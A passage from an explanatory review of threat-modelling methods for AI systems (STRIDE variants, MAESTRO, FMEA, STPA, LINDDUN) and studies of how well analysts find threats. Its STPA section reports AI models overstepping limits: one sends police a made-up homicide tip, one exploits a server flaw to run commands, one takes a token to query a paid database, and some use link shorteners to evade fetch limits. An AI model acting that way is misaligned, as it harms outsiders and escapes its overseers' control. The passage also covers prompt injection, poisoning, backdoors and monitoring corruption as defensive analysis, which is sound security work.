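That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 of the experts', so the participants had to recognise threats rather than think of them. Someone who accepted every suggestion would also have found all 44, along with 52 that the experts hadn't listed. Von der Assen and colleagues concede that users still have to discard the less relevant suggestions, but they don't report how well the participants did so. Ratings of the tool's usability averaged about 62 out of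 100 and ranged from 45 to 85.

In a second trial, a law firm considered using a language model to draft objection letters from its customer records. The tool found ten assets in the architect's drawing. After the architect narrowed the analysis to the confidentiality of customer data while the model was in use, three threats remained. The firm already faced one of them, theft from its existing database. Using the model would add the other two, since sensitive data could leak through the prompt or appear in the output. The suggested defences included removing names before the text reached the model and having someone review each letter.

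The cost estimates are more doubtful. The firm guessed that failed anonymisation might drive customers away between zero and five times in ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. After 100,000 random simulations, the tool gave a middle estimate of 1.82 million francs. Yet even five losses of 300,000 francs, the midpoint of the range, would come to only 1.5 million. A team should check such a figure by hand in this way before showing it to management.

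### MAESTRO's seven layers

All these methods were designed mainly for models and the applications around them. For agents, Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, proposed MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. It divides a system into seven layers and lists typical threats to each:

| Layer | What it contains | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
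| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agents in contact with users and businesses | A false entry in a registry of agents |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the other layers, including security agents | Poisoned data makes a security agent miss an attack |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and monitoring | An attacker corrupts the monitoring data to hide an incident |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | Malicious code in a packaged agent |
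| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | A compromised library |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and document search | Malicious content in the documents an agent retrieves |
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying model | A hidden backdoor |

A team first sorts the parts of its system into these layers, then goes through the threats to each layer and adapts them to that system. Next, it looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4), reaches a running agent and puts malicious data into its store (layer 2). The developers later corrupt the model (layer 1) by updating it with that data. Finally, the team rates the threats, plans defences, and puts them in place while watching for new threats.

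The layers include things that a team drawing only its product is likely to forget, such as its own monitoring tools. An attacker who controls those tools can stay hidden. But Huang's lists are uneven. Four layers list denial of service separately, while none lists prompt injection, which Huang mentions only later, in a section on common designs for agents. The layers also don't show where data travels, so a team still needs a diagram to find the route of an attack.

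Huang argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover adversarial machine learning, autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents, but compares only descriptions of the methods and does not test them. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) later built a prototype agent for monitoring computer networks and analysed it with MAESTRO's seven layers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for public review in June, has ten layers in three domains, so analyses that identify layers by number may soon need converting to the new scheme.

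### Three methods on one company's system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) directly compares some of these methods. A literature search in June 2025 returned 337 studies. Screening titles and abstracts left 137, and reading those in full left eight. The researchers wanted methods designed for generative AI and already validated in a case study. Only two qualified, so they relaxed the case-study requirement and chose three: the AIaaS framework, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI. They excluded STRIDE-AI because it was designed for older kinds of machine learning, and MAESTRO was not among the eight.

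They applied the three methods to a real system from a small or medium-sized German company. It reads customers' e-mails and attachments, then writes market reports tailored to each customer. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. By the formula for STRIDE per element, that makes

2 × 2 + 3 × 27 + 3 × 7 + 6 × 10 = 166 pairs

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues examined only the four processes most closely involved with generative AI and the flows into and out of them, which account for about a third of these pairs.

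To compare the results, they matched each threat to the ten categories in OWASP's previous list for language-model applications. One category, weaknesses in the index used to find documents, did not apply to this system.

| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
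| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| **Covered, out of nine** | **3** | **4** | **4** |

Using all three methods together would have covered no more categories than using ADMIn alone. The company sells reports that a language model helps to write, yet no method led the researchers to one of the more obvious threats, a false figure in a report. No method led them to a supply-chain threat either, although the company depends on a model hosted by Microsoft.

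The difference between three and four is uncertain, because a more generous judge might have given all three methods the same score. The AIaaS framework includes evasion, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe as manipulating outside inputs to alter the model's behaviour or bypass its intended processing. That could easily describe prompt injection, but they gave no credit where a match was unclear. A "yes" means only that a method produced at least one threat in that category. It doesn't mean the method found every such threat, or that an attacker could carry out the ones it found.

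Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven criteria, such as whether the threats mattered, whether the team would have missed them, and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven. ADMIn scored below the other two on most of them, possibly because a third of its framework concerns attacks on models and this company doesn't develop its own models. That is in tension with Kumar and colleagues' argument that their approach suits buyers of AI. All three methods scored worst on threats that involve people's behaviour, which fits their failure to find excessive agency.

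The developers considered prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure the most valuable findings. One said of leaks through cloud services that "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own." The developers wanted templates, brief training and a connection to their existing work-tracking system before adopting any of the methods.

The raters had read a report on the methods and their results but had not used the methods. Their high marks for ThreatFinderAI's ease of use therefore show only how easy they expected it to be, and the mixed usability scores from people who had tried it are better evidence. Results from one system are also weak evidence about others. For example, a company that trains its own models might get much more from ADMIn.

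### New categories or a better drawing?

Many of these methods add new names to STRIDE's list, reasonably assuming that people find the threats a checklist reminds them of. An engineer who reads "elevation of privilege" thinks of somebody becoming an administrator, not of an e-mail that gives orders to a language model. The comparison offers some support for this assumption, since the researchers found prompt injection at all four processes using ADMIn, which has an entry for it, whereas the AIaaS framework has no such entry and was not credited with finding the threat.

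But replacing the old meanings is risky. A newer framework, *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), keeps the six letters and gives each an AI meaning. Spoofing becomes the impersonation of a model, information disclosure becomes model inversion, and elevation of privilege becomes getting around a model's safety training. If the mail team used only these meanings, it could overlook two of its original threats, the stranger who forges a customer's address and the employee who denies approving a refund. The framework is unrelated to Mauri and Damiani's, which has the same name. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) had already asked people to name and version such threat models so that they could discuss them more precisely.

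Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their approach on a chatbot that reads customers' e-mails. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. After they removed markup from the e-mails and told the model where each e-mail began and ended, the rate fell to 15%. This is evidence that the two defences work against those prompts, but it doesn't show that the new categories helped, because an analyst using the ordinary six categories might have chosen the same defences. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also don't describe any attempt to adapt the attacks to the new defences, though a real attacker would do so.

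The other option is to keep STRIDE unchanged and draw more of the system. Three of the five categories that every method missed involve the suppliers of models and libraries, the system prompt, and the permissions that the model's output can use, all of which are easy to leave off a diagram. A team working through a list of threats won't check a supplier that isn't on the diagram. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also found that none of the three methods had symbols for components such as outside machine-learning libraries.

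For the mail assistant, the team could add the model's supplier as an external entity, the system prompt as a data store, and a flow from each to the model. By the usual formula, that adds 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 11 pairs, for a total of 63. These include disclosure of the system prompt and tampering with the flow from the supplier, which covers a model backdoored before delivery. The team should also mark every flow whose text an outsider may have written, and consider prompt injection wherever such a flow reaches a language model. This new rule would flag flow 2, which the simplified encryption rule missed.

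A more detailed diagram takes longer to review. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes entering a demonstration system, Husky AI, into Microsoft's ordinary threat modelling tool, which proposed 96 threats. Engineers often complain that the tool produces too much noise. Even so, improving the diagram and adding a short list of AI attacks for each model seems better than redefining STRIDE, because the team keeps the ordinary threats and can update the list when new attacks appear. No experiment has yet confirmed this. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did not include plain STRIDE in their comparison, so the benefit of the adapted methods over the original remains unmeasured.

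Neither option helps much with misinformation. If the company's model outputs a made-up market figure, nobody has spoofed, tampered with or stolen anything, and the diagram correctly shows a report going from the model to the customer.

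## How can diagrams find failures that no attacker causes?

An out-of-date answer from the mail assistant, like a made-up market figure, can do harm without any attack. Suppose the company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, and an employee adds a new help page but leaves the old one in the store. The model finds the old page and quotes it accurately. The staff member sees that the reply is polite and matches a help page, and approves it. The sending service then delivers it. A customer who trusts the reply returns a toaster on day 45 and gets no money back. No data has crossed a trust boundary without permission, and every part has worked as specified.

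Safety engineers have long analysed such failures in aircraft and power stations. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes two safety-engineering methods and explores how machine-learning teams could use them. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have applied to the space shuttle and US nuclear plants, starts from the parts of a system and the ways each could fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method used in NASA's space programme and in aviation, starts from the harm to avoid and who controls what.

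### Scoring failures part by part

In an FMEA, a team writes down what each part of the system is for, then the ways in which it could fail to do that. For each failure, the team records the effect, the cause and any controls that might catch it. It then gives three scores from 1 to 10. *Severity* is how bad the effect would be, *occurrence* is how likely the cause is to arise, and *detection* is how likely the failure is to get past the controls. Multiplying them gives the risk priority number:

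risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

On the detection scale, a 10 usually means that the controls will almost certainly miss the failure. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in the opposite direction, from least to most likely to be detected, which would give the highest numbers to the failures that are easiest to catch.

Here are two entries for the mail assistant, with invented scores:

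| | Old refund rule | Dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Document store | Language model |
| Function | Give the model the current rules | Answer questions about products |
| Failure mode | An old page remains beside the new one | A draft tells the owner of a heater that smells of burning to keep using it |
| Effect | A customer loses a refund | A house fire |
| Cause | Nobody is responsible for removing old pages | No help page covers the fault, so the model makes up an answer |
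| Control | A staff member checks the draft | A staff member checks the draft |
| Severity | 4 | 10 |
| Occurrence | 6 | 2 |
| Detection | 5 | 6 |
| **Product** | **120** | **120** |

The team found the old refund page because it had defined the store's function as giving the model *current* rules. If it had written only "store help pages", the old page would not have counted as a failure.

The team should deal with the heater first, even though the two products are equal, because a fire can't be undone, whereas the company can still pay a refund late. The team also has least reason to trust the occurrence score of 2, because a new product has no record of rare failures. If the right score were 3, the product of the scores would be 180. A team that acts only on products above 150, for example, would leave both failures alone because of that one guess.

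The product can also fall much more than the danger does. If a second employee checks each draft, the team might lower the detection score for the heater from 6 to 3, which halves the product. But two people who know nothing about heaters will probably approve the same bad draft. In 2019 a joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the product with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight. A software team can get much of the benefit by reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product.

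FMEA's other limitation is that it examines each part of a system separately. Rismani and colleagues point out that analysts have to imagine for themselves how the parts might interact. Suppose an employee correctly replaces the refund page at noon, but the model searches an index that the company rebuilds every night. An analyst checking the parts one by one could easily approve both the store and the index, since each meets its specification, yet customers will receive the old rule for the rest of the day.

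### Who controls what

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed STPA for accidents that come from interactions like this one. It has four steps:

1. Name the *losses* that the people affected want to avoid, and the *hazards*, states of the system that could lead to those losses under bad enough conditions.
2. Draw a control diagram.
3. For each control action, work out when it would be unsafe.
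4. Write *causal scenarios* that explain how each unsafe action could come about.

A control diagram resembles a data flow diagram, but its downward arrows are control actions, such as instructions or permissions, and its upward arrows are feedback, which a controller uses to decide what to do next. Controllers can be people, organisations or software. On the mail assistant's control diagram, the employee who edits help pages would control what the model can find. The team would then try to draw the feedback that tells this employee which pages the model is using, and find that there is none. The employee therefore has no way to notice the old page.

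### The false homicide tip

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed this and other cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had barred the model from buying things, logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data or making "destructive" submissions, but had not banned submitting forms in general.

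One of the pages described a murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site had no description of a suspect. It included a request for the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the test. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives 7 October as the day Anthropic told the police, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

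Nobody attacked anything here, and the model followed its instructions unless a false tip counts as "destructive". If the police had threat-modelled their website, they might well have listed the event under spoofing, as a stranger posing as a witness. But a team at Anthropic would have diagrammed its own test system, with the website as an external entity. Working through STRIDE, it would have looked for ways outsiders could harm the test rather than the reverse.

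An STPA begins with those outsiders. The losses could include detectives wasting time on a false lead, suspicion falling on an innocent person, and a bereaved family being given false hope. The police mentioned some of these people in a statement quoted by Fortune, which refers to the "real victims, grieving families and investigators" in unsolved cases. The hazard is that the model gives made-up information to people outside the test who may believe it.

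A simplified control diagram, based on the public accounts, has three controllers:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | The model and its tools | Set the task and rules, allow internet access, stop a run, notify outsiders | Records of what the model did |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The web page | Open a page, fill in a field, submit a form | The contents of the page |
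| The police website's operators | Incoming tips | Forward a tip or treat it as spam | The text of the tip |

The feedback column shows a gap between the first and last rows. The tip's contact fields were blank, so the police had nobody to ask about it, and Anthropic could learn of the mistake only from its own records.

The standard handbook on STPA, by Leveson and John Thomas (2018), lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The next table applies them to one action by the model and one by Anthropic's staff.

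| Kind of unsafe action | The model submits a form | Staff notify the organisation that received it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No hazard, since the test merely stays incomplete | The police never learn that the tip is false |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The model sends an invented statement to a real organisation | The notice goes to the wrong organisation, which acts on it |
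| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The model submits the form before anyone has checked the text | Detectives have already followed the false lead |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The model submits the same form again and again | Staff report the first false submission but not later ones |

In July the model took the unsafe action in the second row, and the notice to the police came late. The police suffered little because the tip had gone to spam, but Anthropic did not control the spam filter and couldn't have relied on it.

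The causal scenarios then explain why the model might send an invented statement. The model may not separate example text from a message to a real person. Anthropic favours this kind of explanation. It writes that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", but adds that its view may change. Or the instructions may list forbidden actions and omit this one. The feedback may also be useless, because a form can accept a false tip just as it accepts a true one. The browser may also carry out every submission the model requests, with no check before a false tip reaches the police.

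These scenarios need different remedies. Adding "do not submit forms" to the instructions would fix the omission, but the model might not obey. Fortune mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Ordinary code that blocks submissions would prevent the harm in all four scenarios. The delay in noticing the problem needs its own explanation, such as staff not reviewing the records, or an automatic monitor that looked only for other kinds of misbehaviour.

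### What an analysis in July could have listed

An analyst who knew only the task and the instructions could have listed the failure "the model submits false information through a form on a real website". Many web pages have forms, and the ban on destructive submissions suggests that Anthropic had already considered that a submission could do harm. The analyst could hardly have foreseen a murder in Philadelphia, but didn't need to in order to prevent the failure. Running the test on saved copies of web pages, or blocking submissions to sites that had not agreed to take part, would have stopped the tip from reaching the police.

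However, the tables above benefit from hindsight. They cover form submission because that is what went wrong, and leave out opening pages and filling in fields. A complete analysis would have had many more entries, and a team working in July might reasonably have worried more about purchases or stolen passwords. A fair test would give the task and instructions to analysts who had never heard of the incident, then count how many of them listed false submissions and how many other problems they listed as equally urgent.

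An analysis confined to forms would also have missed much in Anthropic's other cases. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos Preview, unable to reach a scientific tool on a university's server, found a script there that would return any file. The model used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw, and exploited that flaw to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee. Other models used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

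Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. STPA covers this under actions that continue too long. An analyst could have listed "the model keeps trying after meeting a restriction" without guessing any of the three methods. Finding a remedy would have been harder than for the forms, because the model has many ways to keep trying.

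### Evidence from machine-learning teams

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess or manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most interviews lasted about an hour. Participants first described their current practices and difficulties, then heard about FMEA and STPA and gave their first impressions.

Rismani and colleagues conclude that both methods could usefully structure work that is now disjointed and inconsistent, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. Martelaro and colleagues were more pessimistic in an earlier study with eight participants. They found that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning, and that teams lacked incentives to use them and underestimated how much effort robust systems take. They still considered a framework of this kind necessary.

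These interviews are better evidence about obstacles than about benefits. Rismani's participants knew from experience how little time their colleagues had, but they were mostly predicting when they talked about the methods. They also specialised in ethical risk, and some joined because earlier participants had recommended them, so they may have been more sympathetic than the average product team. Only two of the 30 were software or research engineers, the people who would have to draw many of the diagrams.

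In a follow-up, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to text-to-image models. They examined how the data is prepared, how the image model is connected to other models, and how the finished product is used. They found technical, social and ethical problems, many of them in the interactions between models, between the product and its users, and between development teams. Evaluating the image model alone could not have covered all of these. The study shows that researchers who know the methods well can produce relevant findings with them, but a product team with a deadline might find fewer.

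In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) tried STPA on a language-model system. Mylius started from a published sketch of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch concerned a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive data. Mylius listed unsafe control actions for the system, worked out causal scenarios for some of them, and concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

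That is plausible, but the comparison is biased towards STPA. Reading an earlier analysis of a system gives an analyst a head start, and a second look by any method might have found something new. The agent was also hypothetical, so nobody can check whether the additional causes would have led to incidents.

### Privacy harms and LINDDUN

Many privacy problems also arise while a system works as designed. Scandariato, Wuyts, Joosen and others at KU Leuven in Belgium developed LINDDUN to find them. A team using LINDDUN draws an ordinary data flow diagram and goes through it as it would with STRIDE, but looks for seven types of privacy threat. The examples here are for the mail assistant.

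| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Someone connects separate pieces of data about a person | The company merges e-mails from a customer's home and work addresses into one profile |
| Identifying | Someone learns who a person is | A complaint sent under a nickname gets a reply with the customer's full name |
| Non-repudiation | A person cannot deny something they may need to deny | A stored e-mail proves that a customer reported a fault in their own employer's product |
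| Detecting | Someone learns that data about a person exists, without reading it | A reply to a stranger reveals that a neighbour is a customer |
| Data disclosure | The system collects, stores or shares more personal data than it needs | The model receives a full order history to answer a question about opening hours |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | People do not know how the system uses their data, or cannot influence it | Customers do not know that a language model reads their e-mails |
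| Non-compliance | The system breaks privacy law, standards or policies | The company keeps old e-mails for longer than the law allows |

Most of these do not require an attacker. The order history reaches the model over flow 4, as the diagram shows, and a STRIDE analyst would move on after confirming that nobody could intercept it. Looking up only the records that a question requires would fix this everyday privacy problem and leave less for an attacker to steal through a hidden instruction.

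Non-repudiation is a goal in STRIDE and a threat in LINDDUN. A company wants proof of which employee approved a refund, but a witness might be willing to talk to the police only if nobody can prove it later. So a team that uses both checklists will sometimes have to choose between the two. On a website for anonymous tips, stronger proof of identity would keep out more false tips, whether from people or models, but it would probably also discourage some genuine witnesses.

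### Question cards for AI

Privacy and security categories don't cover a recruiting model that marks people down for career breaks. PLOT4ai, the Practical Library of Threats for Artificial Intelligence, covers a wider range of threats. Isabel Barberá, a privacy engineer, based its format partly on a card version of LINDDUN. PLOT4ai's first version, from 2022, had 86 cards in eight categories, including security, safety, accessibility, and ethics and human rights.

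Each card has a question, an explanation and recommendations. It also shows which stage of development the question belongs to and which answer points to a threat. If the team isn't sure of the answer, it treats that as a possible threat too, because uncertainty is often the first sign of an accident. The recruiters might not know how many people in the training data had taken career breaks, and with an ordinary checklist they could leave the item blank.

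Using the cards takes less training than STPA, and lawyers or customer-service staff can take part. But the cards are not tied to particular arrows on a diagram, so a team can discuss fairness at length without deciding which part of the system to change. It helps to write the name of a part or flow on every card that reveals a problem. The team can then put the problem through an FMEA or look for the controller that could prevent it.

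### Can analysts find only what they can imagine?

A sceptic could object that all these methods depend on their users' imagination. An FMEA lists only the failures that someone thinks of. An STPA has a more systematic third step, but it starts from losses, and a team that never thinks of the police will not list a detective's wasted time as one. Even with a complete table of unsafe actions, the analysts still have to come up with the causal scenarios. The sceptic could conclude that a diagram helps people foresee a very surprising accident only if they would have thought of it anyway.

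The objection is right about the losses. The best remedy is to involve people who would suffer them, since a police officer would probably think to mention false tips. Records of past incidents also help. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, none of which the department processed. A team that has read about either case can put form submission on its list without having to imagine the failure itself.

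The objection is weaker for the rest of the analysis, because a team can prevent an accident without picturing it. Combining "submit a form" with "given when it causes a hazard" takes some thought, but the team doesn't have to invent a detailed story. A rule against submitting forms to outside organisations would then cover murder tips, visa applications and other cases that nobody has thought of. Broader rules require less foresight. After its investigation, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That prevents false tips, visa applications and break-ins at university servers, whatever causes them. However, a test on saved pages reveals less about what a model will do when a customer connects it to the real web.

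## How many of the real threats do analysts find?

Researchers can estimate how much a method misses by giving several teams the same design and comparing the threats they find with a reference list. They have done this with STRIDE, mostly with students as the analysts.

### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of reported threats that are valid, and *recall* is the share of valid threats that the team reports. Suppose the mail assistant has ten valid threats and a team reports five threats, four of them valid. Then

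precision = 4 / 5 = 0.8

recall = 4 / 10 = 0.4

A team can easily raise its precision if it accepts lower recall, and vice versa. If it reports only the one threat it is sure of, out of ten real ones, it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. In the trial of ThreatFinderAI, anyone who accepted all 96 suggestions would have had a recall of 1 against the experts' 44 threats, but a precision of 44/96, or 0.46.

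An expert can measure precision by checking only the threats on the team's list. Recall also depends on the threats the team missed, and no real system comes with a complete list of its threats. Researchers therefore use a substitute, usually a list drawn up by experts. If the experts know of only eight of the mail assistant's ten threats, including the four the team found, the team's recall appears to be 0.5 when it is really 0.4.

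*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) explores another option, which is to analyse deliberately vulnerable programs and use their known flaws as the reference. The reference list then does not depend on the experts' imagination. But a flaw in code is much more specific than a threat to a design, so someone still has to decide which threats match which flaws.

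### A publishing system and 57 students

When Scandariato and colleagues studied STRIDE, nobody had published figures on how well it worked. Over three years, they had 57 master's students analyse a system that newspapers use to publish digital editions. The students worked in teams of three to five, with about 50 pages of documentation and the catalogue of threat trees from the standard book. The system had no security controls in the first two years, but in the third the students added controls for logins and permissions before starting the analysis.

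| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average number of elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Average working hours per team, all members together | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Valid threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Most of the threats the teams reported were correct, but they missed about two-thirds of those they could have found. They found 1.8 threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 per hour when the time spent writing them up is included.

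Recall varied widely between teams. One team found 53 of the 55 kinds of threat that applied to its part of the system, while another found 8 of 60. The team that found 53 had drawn the smallest diagram, with seven elements. Without that team, average recall in the first two years would have been 0.29. Teams that worked longer did not find more valid threats.

Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that students kept forgetting and found none. They thought the number of possibilities overwhelmed the teams. The teams missed the most threats in denial of service, for which the catalogue has 20 entries. They missed almost three times as many of these threats as they found. The students didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more, perhaps because they had a better idea of what it involved.

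Some evidence suggests that the analysis was still worth doing. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements both before and after using STRIDE. At first they all assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and protection for passwords in transit. But no group revised its requirements without using STRIDE, so part of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the system.

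### What the reference list left out

Two of the researchers built the reference list by choosing the entries in the book's threat trees that applied to the publishing system. They then marked the reports from the first two years independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. Only one marked the third year's reports.

The students could describe a threat once instead of repeating it for every similar element, so the researchers counted an entry as found if a team gave one example of it. A recall of 0.36 therefore means that the teams covered about a third of the applicable entries. It doesn't measure how many of the vulnerable places they checked, since a team that mentions eavesdropping on one flow may still leave another flow unprotected. Listing every threat to every element would have produced 214 threats for the average diagram.

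The marking rules also counted a threat as valid only if it matched an entry in the catalogue. A team that reported a real threat missing from the catalogue would have lost precision and gained no recall. Under these rules, a team analysing the mail assistant would get credit for prompt injection only if an older entry resembled it.

The results also may not apply to professionals, because the participants were students. The students had three lectures and a four-hour lab session, and about half their grade depended on the course projects. Most practitioners at Microsoft, by comparison, reportedly had at most two hours of training in threat modelling. The study is therefore good evidence about motivated beginners who follow the method closely. Professionals know their own product and have seen real attacks, so they might find more threats, but they might also stop sooner because they have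 other work to do.

### Two ways of going through a diagram

Student teams are better suited to comparing methods, because researchers can give many teams the same task and assign the methods at random. Katja Tuma and Riccardo Scandariato used 110 students to compare STRIDE per element with *STRIDE per interaction*, in which analysts consider a sender, a flow and a receiver together. For the mail assistant, one interaction would be the mail intake passing an e-mail to the language model. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, who analysed a home monitoring system.

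| | Original, per element | Original, per interaction | Repetition, per element | Repetition, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid threats per team | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Invalid threats per team | 14.2 | 15 | 11.25 | 9.50 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Valid threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

Per element did slightly better than the other variant in the original study and slightly worse in the repetition, but none of these differences in precision or speed was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two variants were equivalent, which they defined as precision within five percentage points and speed within half a threat per hour. They could not show equivalence, so there may be a real difference that the experiment was too small to detect. The original study found a significant difference in recall, which the repetition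 did not measure.

Precision was low in the repetition partly because Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as invalid if the team had not described it properly, even if the team had put the right kind of threat on the right element. One team in the per-element group had 63 invalid threats. Without that team, the group's average number of invalid threats would fall from 11.25 to about 6.5. So the precision values of 0.40 here and 0.81 in the publishing study do not show that one set of students was twice as accurate as the other.

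### Do the diagrams help?

All these teams had a diagram, so their results can't show what the diagram contributed. *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 24 master's students and two similar open-source programs. Each student analysed both programs using the source code and a short description, but had a data flow diagram for only one of them. The diagram included notes on security features and links to the relevant code. Half the students had the diagram in the first week and half in the second.

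The six tasks included finding which services another service connects to, whether those connections use encryption, and which service handles authorisation. Students averaged 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0025). They took about 35 minutes either way. The diagram helped most with tracing connections, where the average score doubled, because students could follow the arrows instead of having to recognise three technologies in the code to find every connection.

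The diagram did not help students support their answers. When they had to point to the code that proved each answer, they scored 2.71 out of 9 with the diagram and 3.08 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who often used the links to the code scored much higher than those who rarely did, but they had chosen to use the links and may have been more careful.

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a study plan, points out that earlier research had not examined how to help people decide whether a suggested threat is real. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list that mixed real threats with made-up ones. Adding a data flow diagram had no significant effect on how well the students told them apart. Some students also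 had a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between parts of a system in time order, and they perceived data flow diagrams as more useful.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks and the comparisons differ. Schneider and colleagues asked for facts that were often written on the diagram, and people without it had to search through code. Mbaka and colleagues asked people to judge whether an attack would work, and compared two kinds of diagram of the same system. For the mail assistant, a data flow diagram makes it easy to see that customer records reach the language model. Deciding whether a hidden instruction could get those records past the staff member takes other knowledge. A sequence diagram might help more with that because it shows whether approval comes before sending.

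Neither experiment measured how many threats people find when they start from a blank list. Students in both experiments also received a finished diagram, so the results could not show any benefit from the discussions a team has while drawing its own.

### Two teams of professionals

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed seven people from the automotive industry, most of them experienced in threat analysis, as they examined a phone app that updates a vehicle's software. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, listing threats first and ranking them afterwards. A team of four used a variant called eSTRIDE, first deciding which assets mattered most and marking them on the diagram, then looking only for threats to those assets. Each team had two sessions of up to three hours.

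| | Ranking last (STRIDE) | Ranking first (eSTRIDE) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats written down | 27 | 13 |
| Valid, high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Valid, medium priority | 2 | 1 |
| Valid, low priority | 6 | 4 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |

The team that ranked first found twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE team, including all four that the STRIDE team found. It did not find them sooner, because preparing the diagram took most of the first session. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early, but many of its entries lacked a plausible attack. One entry read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked."

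Tuma and colleagues report a precision of 1 for both teams because neither recorded a threat that was clearly wrong. That figure excludes the vague entries. Counting them as invalid would lower the STRIDE team's precision to 12/27, or 0.44.

The researchers had no complete list of threats and did not calculate recall, but the overlap between the teams' lists gives an upper limit. The teams found 12 and 13 valid threats, six of which were on both lists, so together they found 19. The STRIDE team's recall was therefore at most 12/19, or 0.63, and at most 4/8 for high-priority threats, so experienced people evidently miss many threats too.

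Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation for the two teams gives

estimated total = 12 × 13 / 6 = 26

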